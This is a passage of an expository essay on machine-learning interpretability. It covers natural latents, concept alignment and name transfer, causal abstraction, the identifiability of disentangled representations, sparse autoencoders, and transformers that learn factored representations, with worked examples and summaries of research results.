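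They then prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to carry over to another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for everything that the two observations have in common, a condition called mediation. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

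mediation: p(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = p(X₁ | Λ) · p(X₂ | Λ)
redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated portions have the same temperature, so measuring either portion reveals it. Given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about those in the other.

The theorem states that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Everything the two observations share must pass through Bob's variable. Alice can work out Λ from either observation, so Λ is part of what the observations share, and Bob's variable must determine it. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each alone, which is the redundancy condition.

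The result also holds approximately. Suppose Bob describes a coin by its exact bias, while Alice notes only whether it lands mostly heads or mostly tails. Unless the bias is close to one half, Alice will almost certainly get the same answer from either of two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias accounts for everything the batches have in common, so it nearly determines her answer.

This is a strong result about information, but its proof shows that it is far from a result about understanding. If Bob's variable is X₁, he has stored only one raw observation. Alice's concept is a function of that observation, yet he may not know what the concept is or how to compute it.

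The grain whose pattern depends on a random seed reveals a second gap. If the figure is fixed and different seeds give different patterns on both halves of the picture, either half is enough, in principle, to work out the seed. Once the seed is known, neither half gives any more information about the other. The seed is therefore a natural latent, although no ordinary viewer can recognise it. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that both agents predict the observations equally well. A viewer who cannot tell the patterns apart cannot predict one half from the other. The guarantee therefore covers human observers only for aspects of the world that they already predict as well as the machine does.

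Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, commenters object that even people use different abstractions. One describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the island's purpose, and the navigators struggled as much with the anthropologists' maps. A defender of the hypothesis concedes that needs affect which abstractions people use, so a tribe on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow. The defender claims only that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so that two people who have the concept of snow have the same one. On this version of the hypothesis, a machine could have a natural abstraction that its user lacks.

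*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that learners may come to share abstractions because they face similar pressures, just as sharks and dolphins came to look alike despite having very different ancestors. Such agreement could be real and useful but disappear when the architecture or the training changes.

### Human and network dimensions compared

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. One test measured how often vision networks encoding pictures and language models encoding the captions placed the same items close together. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave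 open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. The test also compared the networks only with each other, not with people.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared neural networks with people in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Picking the odd one out leaves the most similar pair, so a large set of choices shows which properties people use to judge similarity. The analysis gives each object a non-negative number for each dimension and fits these numbers so that two objects with high values on the same dimensions tend to be left as the pair.

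Mahner and colleagues compared about 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 everyday objects with choices derived from VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier, using the similarity of its internal activations. Both sets of choices yielded dimensions that people could label. The human dimensions mainly reflected semantic properties, such as whether something is an animal, while the network's mainly reflected visual ones. Some of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret on their own but differed substantially from the human dimensions when the two were compared directly.

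A second comparison from the same year gave more support to convergence. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices on the same 1,854 objects from a language model and from a model that also handles images. The choices yielded 66 dimensions for each model, which were largely interpretable and grouped objects much as people do. The contrast with VGG-16 suggests that the result depends heavily on a network's training data. This does not show that the newer models discovered the same structure in the world independently, because they learned from text written by people, which already sorts objects into animals, tools and food. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* anticipated this, noting that a model trained to predict English captions has a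 reason to learn English-language abstractions.

Such agreement supports the assumption that some learned variables match human concepts, and it would make those variables easier to find with few labels. It provides little information about the variables that did not match, because the odd-one-out task detects only properties that affect the choice. Rane and colleagues also caution that similar representations do not guarantee that a model uses human-understandable concepts in a human-like way.

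People can also understand a property without relying on it. Someone who groups photographs by whether they show animals can still recognise roundness when a network groups them by shape, so the visual dimensions of VGG-16 are not opaque just because people rely on them less. Conversely, most people recognise a friend at once but cannot say which facial proportions they used. A network that relied on exactly the same proportions would match their judgements about every face, but they would still have no words for its variables.

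## When a human name can be given to a learned variable

The variables in a model trained without labels have no names, and calling one of them "size" helps only if it represents roughly what a person means by the word. Marconato and colleagues call attaching such names "name transfer". In their game with knobs, a person turns the size knob and, if they can tell which learned variable responds, names that variable "size".

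Researchers can't directly vary the factors that produced an ordinary photograph, so they collect or construct pictures annotated with a concept, run them through the encoder and look for variables that match the annotations. If a model is trained on annotations, its variables already have names, but a person still needs to check that the variable called "size" behaves as they expect size to behave.

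### The two conditions

Marconato and colleagues define a property, which they call alignment, that makes name transfer possible. The fuller term concept alignment avoids confusion with the unrelated problem of aligning AI systems with human values. Each named variable Mⱼ must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) picks out the one understandable factor that the variable tracks, μⱼ is the function that turns this factor into the variable's value, and Nⱼ is random noise unrelated to the factors. The definition has two conditions:

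- **D1.** As long as the tracked factor stays fixed, the variable does not change, even when someone forces other factors to change. Every understandable factor must also have at least one variable that tracks it.
- **D2.** As the tracked factor increases, the variable's average over the noise always rises or always falls.

D1 lets the person identify which variable belongs to the knob, and D2 lets them predict what a further turn will do. Both conditions allow the factors to be reordered, rescaled, or related to the variables by a curve that never changes direction. Several variables may track the same factor, because each still corresponds to only one concept. Marconato and colleagues explain that the noise term allows for variation in how a model learns its concepts, but the definition does not limit the amount of noise. A variable equal to size plus a random error a hundred times larger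 would satisfy D1 and D2, although nobody could use it to tell the size of a single figure.

The 2023 definition is stricter than the one Marconato and colleagues gave in 2022. In the earlier version, fixing a factor had to fix its variable regardless of the values of the other understandable factors. The later version extends this to all remaining factors, so a named variable also must not respond to something the observer cannot recognise.

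### Size, texture and three candidate variables

Suppose a figure has a size s, which the observer understands, and a texture value t, which is opaque to them. Both lie between 0 and 1. A model might represent size with any of three variables.

The variable 2s + 1 satisfies both conditions because it does not change with texture and rises from 1 to 3 as the figure grows. The person can see that it stands for size without knowing the formula.

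The variable s + 0.5t fails D1. With the size held at 0.4, changing the texture from 0 to 1 moves the variable from 0.4 to 0.9, as much as increasing the size by 0.5 would. The observer would see the number change while the figure looked the same. The 2022 disentanglement condition does not detect this failure because it compares s only with other understandable factors, and t is not one of them.

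The third variable is the fractional part of s + 0.5, which is what remains after removing any whole number. It satisfies D1, because texture has no effect on it, but it fails D2. A size of 0.2 gives 0.7, while a size of 0.6 gives 1.1, which becomes 0.1 once the whole number is removed. The variable rises until the figure reaches half its maximum size, then drops to zero and starts rising again.

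This variable keeps almost all information about size, since only the two extreme sizes, 0 and 1, share a value. But labeling it "size" would make an explanation misleading, because a reader who saw a positive weight beside that word would expect larger figures to get more points. If a classifier gave the variable a weight of 3, the figure of size 0.2 would get 2.1 points and the figure of size 0.6 would get 0.3.

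Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement of the representation. A disentangled variable encodes one factor, but its encoding could shuffle that factor's values arbitrarily or give different sizes the same number. D2 rules out such encodings. It is deliberately cautious, since a person who knew the rule "add a half and drop the whole number" could learn to read the third variable too.

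### Concepts that share a block of variables

D2 assumes that a factor's values have an order, but the shapes square, ellipse and heart have none. Models usually represent such a factor with one variable per category. An object's position poses a different problem, because people may describe it with two coordinates while a model stores it as a distance and a direction.

A point 3 units to the right of the origin and 4 units up has polar coordinates of distance 5 and angle about 53 degrees. Moving the point to the right changes both numbers, and so does moving it up. Neither polar variable matches the horizontal or vertical coordinate, so D1 fails for each variable separately. Together, however, the two variables contain exactly the information in the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and a person can name the pair "position".

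Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to blocks by dividing the factors and the named variables into groups and requiring each group of variables to depend on only one group of factors. Mixing within a group is acceptable if the average relation is invertible, so that the factors can be recovered, and "simulatable", so that a person can work through it in their head. Rotating the axes and then rescaling them meets both conditions. A conformal map, which may bend a grid into curves while preserving the angles at which lines cross, can be invertible but too hard for a person to follow. The concepts in a group should also be related, because a group that mixed nose shape with sky colour would make name transfer much harder.

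Higgins and colleagues found two rotation variables in their model. Neither rises steadily as a figure turns, but as a block the two could still represent "rotation". However, their pattern depends on the shape, so changing a heart to a square at a fixed angle can change both variables. The block satisfies D1 only if it also includes shape, and even then nobody could recover the program's rotation setting for a square.

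Simulatability has no formula. It depends on what a particular person knows and can keep in mind, and Marconato and colleagues leave its assessment to user studies. Extending the definition to blocks thus makes it more realistic, but a psychological condition replaces one that a computer can check.

### When one concept causes another

Heating a piece of metal until it glows also changes its colour, so temperature and colour are not disentangled. Someone who knows this would not name a learned variable "temperature" if raising it had no corresponding effect on the variable for colour.

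Concept alignment can still hold when one factor affects another. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model has one variable for a metal's temperature in Celsius, another for its temperature in Fahrenheit and a third for its colour. When the metal heats up, all three variables change because the model observes both a higher temperature and a different colour. When someone changes only the colour, only the colour variable changes. If someone sets temperature and colour separately, each variable follows its own factor. The model can show these effects without linking its variables internally, since the causal link is in the metal.

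The situation changes if the person intervenes on the machine's variables instead. Suppose the person's causal model includes an arrow from temperature to colour, while the machine's treats the two as independent. The person can then predict the effect of heating the metal in two ways. They can work out the new colour and translate both values into the machine's variables, or they can translate only the temperature, set the machine's temperature variable and let the machine's model determine the rest. Only the first method changes the machine's colour variable.

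If the two routes always agreed, the machine's model would be a causal abstraction of the person's, meaning that interventions on one have matching effects in the other. The metal example fails this test even though each variable is perfectly aligned with its concept. This matters most to a user who cannot heat the metal and can only change the model's variables and see what follows. A concept bottleneck model that predicts each concept separately from the picture has the same limitation, because overwriting its value for temperature updates the final prediction but not its value for colour.

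### What happens without a limit on complexity

Definitions of causal abstraction usually do not require that a person can understand the translation between the two systems. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares a neural network with a simple algorithm that might describe how it solves a task, and examines what a successful match shows when the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

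One task uses sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

To test whether a language model uses this algorithm, Sutter and colleagues translate a layer's activations into new coordinates and assign some of them to the intermediate variable. They replace the values of these coordinates with those from a different sentence, translate the result back into activations and let the model finish. The test succeeds if the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They train the translation to make the test succeed as often as possible, then measure how often it succeeds on new cases.

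A flexible non-linear translation matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights, at every tested size. Such a model cannot do the task, so it would be odd to conclude that it had been following the algorithm. The translation also found good matches in small trained models that had failed to learn the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer translation gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. A linear translation gave a nearly perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

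Sutter and colleagues also prove that a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the steps of the algorithm.
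5. The network solves the task.

The theorem assumes that the layers' activations still identify the input and that, for any desired answer, some activations produce it. Intuitively, a sufficiently complex translation can then connect the two without revealing how the network normally computes. The theorem does not show that anyone can learn this translation from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one experiment, a non-linear translation reached only about 50% for an algorithm that copies its first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the translation's limited capacity.

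These results support Marconato and colleagues' decision to require a simple relation as well as a matching one. Without some limit, success under interventions may reflect the power of the translation more than the contents of the network. However, the results do not show that monotonic or linear relations are the correct limit. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they find no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy. D2 has a different justification, since it limits the relation to what a person can follow, however the network encodes the concept.

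### Alignment and faithfulness

An explainer could therefore produce a variable that rises steadily with size but is a very complicated function of the network's activations. The person would understand the variable, but it might have little to do with how the network reaches its answer.

Marconato and colleagues distinguish concept alignment, which is how well the concepts an explainer extracts match a person's concepts, from faithfulness, which is how well those extracted concepts reflect the model's own representation. A stripe detector may agree with a person about every photograph and still be unfaithful if the network it is supposed to explain identifies zebras by the savannah behind them. A complete copy of the activations would be faithful to the model but meaningless to most people.

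An invertible translation between the activations and the extracted concepts provides a good basis for faithfulness, because no information is lost. However, learning one can take many labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues consider n binary concepts, each present or absent, and a representation that contains exactly the same information in an unknown code. The concepts have 2ⁿ combinations. If the code is arbitrary, any state of the representation may correspond to any combination, so learning the code can take up to 2ⁿ examples.

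Suppose two binary variables encode the presence or absence of two concepts. M₁ copies the first concept, and M₂ is 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present. This code is invertible, but switching the first concept changes both variables. There are 24 one-to-one ways to assign the four machine states to the four combinations of concepts. Only eight are aligned, because an aligned code can vary only in which variable stands for which concept and whether 1 means present or absent for each.

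If the representation is aligned, the person can switch each concept once and see which variable responds, so the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of concepts. Ten concepts then take about 10 examples, compared with up to 1,024 for an unaligned code. With 30 concepts, the upper limit for the unaligned code exceeds one billion. These figures assume no noise and full control over every concept. The upper limits also assume the worst possible code, and a real network's code may have regularities that make it easier to learn. The comparison still gives a practical reason, beyond readability, to align a model's representation during training.

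### How much alignment communication needs

Concept alignment is not enough for communication, because an inattentive or overloaded user can misread even a perfectly aligned explanation. Marconato and colleagues consider how an explanation is presented about as important as what it contains, although they do not address interface design.

Alignment need not be perfect either, because small mismatches in meaning may be harmless. The acceptable amount depends on the use. A 5% mismatch may matter more to a surgeon using a variable for joint damage than to someone sorting photographs by hair colour. Alignment can also be local, as with the apple classifier that must match its user on red but not on blue. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues suggest restricting their definition to the range of factor values found in the relevant inputs.

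A name that fits a learned variable over only one range of inputs is adequate only while the inputs stay in that range. For example, if s is a figure's size, the fractional part of s + 0.5 rises steadily for figures below half size, so someone who had seen only small figures would reasonably name it "size". But a figure just above half size would get a value close to zero.

### Measuring alignment

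Marconato and colleagues measured alignment in GlanceNets with linear DCI, which they adapted from an existing measure of disentanglement. They rescale the factors and the learned variables to between 0 and 1, then fit a linear regression that predicts each understandable factor from all the variables. The absolute weights of this regression show which variables help to predict which factors. The alignment score is

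alignment = 1 − Σⱼ ρⱼHⱼ,  Hⱼ = −Σᵢ bⱼᵢ log bⱼᵢ

where bⱼᵢ is the share of variable j's total weight that goes to factor i, and ρⱼ is variable j's share of all the weight in the regression. The base of the logarithm is the number of factors. Hⱼ is therefore 0 if variable j helps to predict a single factor and 1 if its weight is spread evenly over all of them. Two variables that track the same factor do not lower the score, in keeping with the definition.

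A second number, explicitness, measures the accuracy of the regression. It equals 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, because two values drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6. Always predicting the average of an evenly spread factor gives an explicitness of 0.5.

Marconato and colleagues later recommended measuring D1 and D2 separately. For D1, they suggest the interventional robustness score, which is based on how far the variable moves when one factor is held fixed and the others are forced to new values. The table shows how these ideas apply to the three candidate variables for size, assuming that s and t are independent and evenly spread, that a second understandable factor has a perfect variable of its own, and that the regression has no penalty on its weights.

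| Variable | D1 | D2 | Alignment score | Explicitness for size | Largest shift from its average when only t is forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s + 1 | Passes | Passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s + 0.5t | Fails | Passes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Fractional part of s + 0.5 | Passes | Fails | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |

All three variables get a perfect alignment score. The score depends only on how a variable's weight is divided among the understandable factors, and texture is not one of them. The sign of the weights and the shape of the relation do not affect it. Explicitness distinguishes the three, but s + 0.5t still scores 0.9, so it could easily be mistaken for a slightly noisy measure of size. If both alignment and explicitness are perfect and each factor has one variable, the relation must be linear and the variable meets both conditions. Linear DCI can also understate alignment, because the regression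 fits imperfectly when the relation between a variable and its factor is curved.

Forcing t reveals the texture in s + 0.5t only if the experimenter can control texture. The interventional robustness score, as Marconato and colleagues describe it, averages the effects of interventions on the understandable factors, so it would also miss texture unless someone added texture to those factors. It also reveals nothing about D2, because the fractional part does not respond to other factors.

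For D2, they suggest a rank correlation. The experimenter changes one factor by various amounts, keeps the others fixed and checks whether larger changes in the factor produce larger changes in the average representation. The fractional part scores badly. For example, increasing the size from 0.2 to 0.4 moves it by 0.2, but so does increasing the size from 0.1 to 0.9. The check can also give low scores to variables that satisfy D2. The cube of s always rises with s, but it rises by only 0.064 when the size goes from 0 to 0.4, and by 0.488 for the smaller increase from 0.8 to 1. Because the check uses averages, it also does not detect noise that makes individual readings unreliable.

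According to Marconato and colleagues, no existing measure of alignment suits factors that influence one another or human concepts that combine several factors. Alignment is therefore defined for the metal's temperature and colour, but there is no established way to measure it.

### How well aligned GlanceNets are

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, the rendered robot-arm images of MPI3D and the celebrity photographs of CelebA. Both models had the same encoder architecture and learned their concepts and the classification task together. The classes were artificial. A random linear rule over the continuous factors divided the dSprites images into two classes, and a clustering algorithm produced ten classes for MPI3D and four for CelebA.

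The researchers made 15 comparisons, varying the share of training pictures with concept annotations from 1% to 100%. GlanceNets had the higher linear DCI alignment score in 13 of them and comparable classification accuracy in 14. The difference in alignment reached 15% on dSprites and was at least 8% on MPI3D. On CelebA, it was almost 8% when every training picture had annotations. GlanceNets also scored higher on CelebA with 25% and 50% of the annotations, but slightly lower with 10%, and both methods struggled with 1%. The CelebA results varied noticeably with the random starting weights, so they are averaged over seven runs.

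Both methods reached high alignment with only 1% of the annotations on dSprites and MPI3D, where the pictures cover essentially every combination of factors. They needed many more labels on photographs. The best GlanceNets used a β of about 1, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the annotations. The improvement therefore did not come from raising β, which had helped Higgins and colleagues separate the dSprites factors without labels.

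The experiments tested D2 less thoroughly than they tested the absence of mixing among annotated factors. Each CelebA attribute is either present or absent, and a factor with two values satisfies D2 if the variable's average differs between them. Linear DCI also did not measure whether the named variables responded to anything outside the annotations. In CelebA, this leaves out everything about a face except ten attributes. Five of the ten describe hair colour or baldness, and the alignment score counted them as a single concept.

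## Whether the split can be learned from data alone

The annotations that GlanceNets relied on take time and money to produce. A model that found the understandable factors in unlabelled pictures would save both and would strongly support the premise that a model can learn variables matching those factors. Whether a model can do this depends on identifiability, which means that the data and the modelling assumptions together determine the learned variables.

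Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define identifiability for models that generate observations from latent variables. Let θ stand for everything such a model learns about its latent variables and its decoder. The model is identifiable if

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every x implies θ = θ′

In other words, two versions of the model that produce the same distribution of pictures must be the same version. This requirement is too strict in practice, because listing the variables in a different order would violate it. Researchers therefore allow the versions to differ by harmless changes, usually reordering and rescaling the variables. Mixing two variables is not harmless if a person wants to name them.

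### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose that hair colour G₁ and lighting G₂ vary independently across a set of portraits, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

Z₁ = (G₁ + G₂)/√2,  Z₂ = (G₂ − G₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, their covariance of (1 − 1)/2 = 0 means they are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation also produces the same portraits.

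The two pairs are very different for a person adjusting one variable at a time. Raising hair colour by one unit raises Z₁ by 0.71 and lowers Z₂ by 0.71, so neither Z₁ nor Z₂ can be called "hair colour", and both fail condition D1. But no number of unlabelled portraits could show that a model had learned Z rather than G.

The same problem arises with distributions other than the bell curve. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. For example, two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating them directly would turn the square into a diamond, but converting each factor to a bell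 curve, rotating, and converting back preserves the distribution. This sends the pair (0.5, 0.5) to itself and (0.8, 0.5) to about (0.72, 0.28), so changing only the first factor again changes both variables.

The theorem applies when the learner has only the observations and nothing restricts how the factors produce them. It assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Learning without labels can still succeed on a particular data set, because the network's architecture or the training method may happen to favour the right variables, as they presumably did when Higgins and colleagues separated position from size in dSprites. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and argue that a method needs biases that suit the data.

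If G₂ were an opaque factor instead of lighting, Z₁ and Z₂ would each be half understandable and half opaque. The data would then not determine even the boundary between the understandable and opaque groups.

### Good models that nobody can pick out

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models without labels. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven data sets, with six settings of each variant's main parameter and 50 random starting points. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Variant and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point.

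Some of these models separated the factors well, but Locatello and colleagues could not reliably identify those models without the true factors, either from reconstruction error or from the other quantities available without labels. Settings that worked on one data set were of little use on another. A model with transferred settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too.

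### A few labels

Labels directly distinguish between factors that fit the data equally well. In the portrait example, G₁ predicts recorded hair colours perfectly, while Z₁ has a correlation of only 0.71 with them. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues tested how many labels this takes. They trained over 52,000 models on four data sets, including dSprites, and gave each method either 100 labelled examples (about 0.01% of dSprites) or 1,000.

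Even 100 labelled examples were enough to pick out good models from those trained without labels. Using the labels during training usually worked better than using them only to choose a model, and did so in 70.5% of comparisons with 100 examples. Results were only slightly worse when the labels for each factor were reduced to at most five values, or when 10% of the values were replaced at random.

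These methods aim to recover single factors, and whoever writes the labels decides which factors get names. Most of the experiments supplied labels for every factor, which is impossible if some factors are opaque to the people doing the labelling. The experiment that came closest to testing the split labelled only two randomly chosen factors. With 100 labelled examples, training on these partial labels was no better than using them to select a model, but with 1,000 it did better in 62.6% of comparisons. Locatello and colleagues describe separating some factors from an entangled remainder as a different problem, for which the existing scores are unsuitable. They also acknowledge that people cannot label data they cannot interpret. The study shows that labels work, but because its labels came with the data sets, it does not show that annotators could have supplied them.

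### Auxiliary variables

A second observation can sometimes replace labels for the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each picture or measurement x comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of recording or a class label. The factors must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change with u.

Suppose u indicates whether a portrait was shot in a studio or outdoors. Hair colour has variance 1 in both settings, but lighting has variance 1 in the studio and 4 outdoors. The rotated variables are still independent in the studio. Outdoors, each has variance (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. A model that requires the variables to be independent in both settings can therefore rule out the rotated pair.

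Ruling out every other way of mixing the factors requires more variation. If both the mean and variance of each factor can change, the theorem requires 2n + 1 suitable values of u for n factors, or five for two factors. The decoder must also map different latent values to different outputs, before any noise. Under these and some technical conditions, the model recovers each factor separately, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each variable.

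The bell curve is again an exception if only the means change. If outdoor portraits were brighter on average but equally varied, for example, Z₁ and Z₂ would remain independent in both places and the 45-degree ambiguity would return.

In simulations with five hidden sources and 40 time segments, the method's average correlation with the true sources was above 0.95, while three ordinary variants of the variational autoencoder failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to text.

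The theorem treats all factors alike, so no one has to decide which ones are understandable. It would recover a detail of skin texture that has no name as accurately as hair colour, provided that both varied with u in the required way. The output is a list of separate variables with no indication of which ones a person would recognise.

### Pairs of pictures

Many image models learn from pairs of a picture and an altered copy, such as one with a different crop or shifted colours. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) calls whatever the alteration leaves unchanged "content" and whatever it may change "style". Training gives both versions nearly the same representation, and spreads the representations of different pictures as widely as possible so that the network cannot give every picture the same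 one.

The learned representation provably contains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content itself implies. This holds even if the factors depend on one another or content causes style. The proof assumes that content never changes between the two versions of a picture, that every style factor has some chance of changing, that the number of content variables is known, and that the mapping from factors to pictures is smooth and invertible.

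The theorem guarantees recovery of the content block only as a whole. If hair colour and age both belong to content, the learned variables may mix them in any invertible way, so a person could name the block but not the individual variables in it.

The choice of alterations determines what goes into the block, sometimes in ways the designer didn't intend. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained networks on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including teapots, hares and dragons. When small crops were the only alteration, the representation predicted the background colour perfectly but the kind of object only 14% of the time, no better than chance. When they also distorted the colours, the representation predicted the kind of object perfectly and retained almost nothing about the background colour.

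The content block also doesn't have to be understandable. Altering only the colours of a grainy dSprites image would leave the grain pattern in that block.

### Recovering only the chosen concepts

People who want to name only a few properties may not need to recover the rest. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept as a direction in a latent space. Redness, for example, is a vector a, and a picture with latent code Z has redness ⟨a, Z⟩, the sum of the entries of Z weighted by the entries of a. The learner receives one general data set and several filtered ones, such as pictures of dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise, as long as its errors follow a bell curve.

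If the filters are sufficiently varied, n + 2 data sets are typically enough to recover n concepts, though not each concept's scale or starting point. Recovering five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions would take about seven data sets, while Rajendran and colleagues say that recovering all the dimensions would usually take about 1,000. For any two concepts, one data set must involve the first but not the second. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variation in the true ones.

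This fits the split well. The theorem doesn't cover directions that no filter involves, so the opaque factors can remain mixed there. But the split also depends on the person who chooses the filters, since the mathematics would work equally well with a filter based on an instrument reading that meant nothing to the user.

Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to truthfulness in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Adjusting its activations raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. For this experiment they assumed that the model already represented truth as a direction, so the result does not test whether the theorem can find such a concept.

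### Shortcuts in concept-based models

Concept-based models can also learn from labels for the final task alone, which are much easier to collect than labels for every concept. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, show why accurate predictions are then poor evidence that the concepts are right. A model can take what they call a reasoning shortcut, making correct predictions from the wrong concepts. In their example, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether the sum is odd. The intended concepts are the values of the digits, but a model that registers only whether each digit is odd or even will make the same predictions.

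There can be millions of shortcuts. Suppose one network reads both digits, the rule "is the sum odd?" is fixed, and the training data include every pair. The answer will always be right if the network reads every digit as one of the same parity, or every digit as one of the opposite parity. This allows 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 ways to read the ten digits, only one of which is correct.

A model that also learns the rule can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues consider training pairs in which an even digit never comes before an odd one. A model could code even as 0 and odd as 1, then subtract the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but the wrong answer, −1, for a 4 followed by a 3.

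They prove that under suitable conditions training identifies both the concepts and the rule. In their experiments, however, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. The parity shortcut also fits the split poorly. "Odd" is an understandable concept, but the explanation would mislead because the user expects the variable to represent the digit's value.

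### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It needs no concept labels, so the same uncertainty arises. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), earlier work found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data need not produce the same dictionary. The paper gives four conditions on which identifiability depends:

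- The features reconstruct the activations accurately.
- The data cover the range of activations densely enough.
- Concepts that occur together are sufficiently distinct.
- Concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

Stripes and hooves illustrate the last condition. If they always appeared together, no amount of data would show whether they were one feature or two.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) derives a related result for the neurons of the original network. If there are enough neurons, the best encoders recover the latent variables up to a linear transformation. This still permits the 45-degree rotation, so it does not give each variable its own neuron. Requiring activity to be non-negative and limiting its total energy removes the ambiguity, and each neuron then represents one variable. With too few neurons, the variables are spread over many neurons, but a sparse method can in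 principle separate them. These guarantees depend on the assumption that the data come from sparse latent variables, and they do not establish whether anyone would recognise those variables.

### Networks that separate factors unprompted

The strongest evidence that labels may be unnecessary comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token in artificial sequences. Five hidden random processes ran in parallel to generate each sequence. Each combination of their outputs appeared as one of 432 tokens, and the token's number didn't reveal that it had five parts.

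A network could track every joint state of the five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, and larger networks with ample room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost useful information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, recovering the lost accuracy. This suggests that networks tend to learn separate factors even when doing so reduces accuracy, at least early in training.

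The finding is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which allows for this kind of inductive bias. It makes learning the factors without labels look more promising, but the networks were small and the data was artificial. The networks also separated two-dimensional blocks, not single variables. Shai and colleagues used their knowledge of the hidden processes to locate the blocks, and they write that finding such subspaces without it will require new tools.

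The experiment is also an unusually clear example of recovery without human understanding. The transformer kept the five processes apart, even though they are mathematical constructions that a person reading the token numbers would have no reason to recognise.

### What has to come from outside the data

Even a method that recovered every factor perfectly could not find the split from the pictures alone. The right split differs between an observer who confuses red and green and one who does not, even when the pictures are the same. A method that receives only the pictures must return the same split for both observers, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Captions would help, but only because they contain information about their writers' vocabulary.

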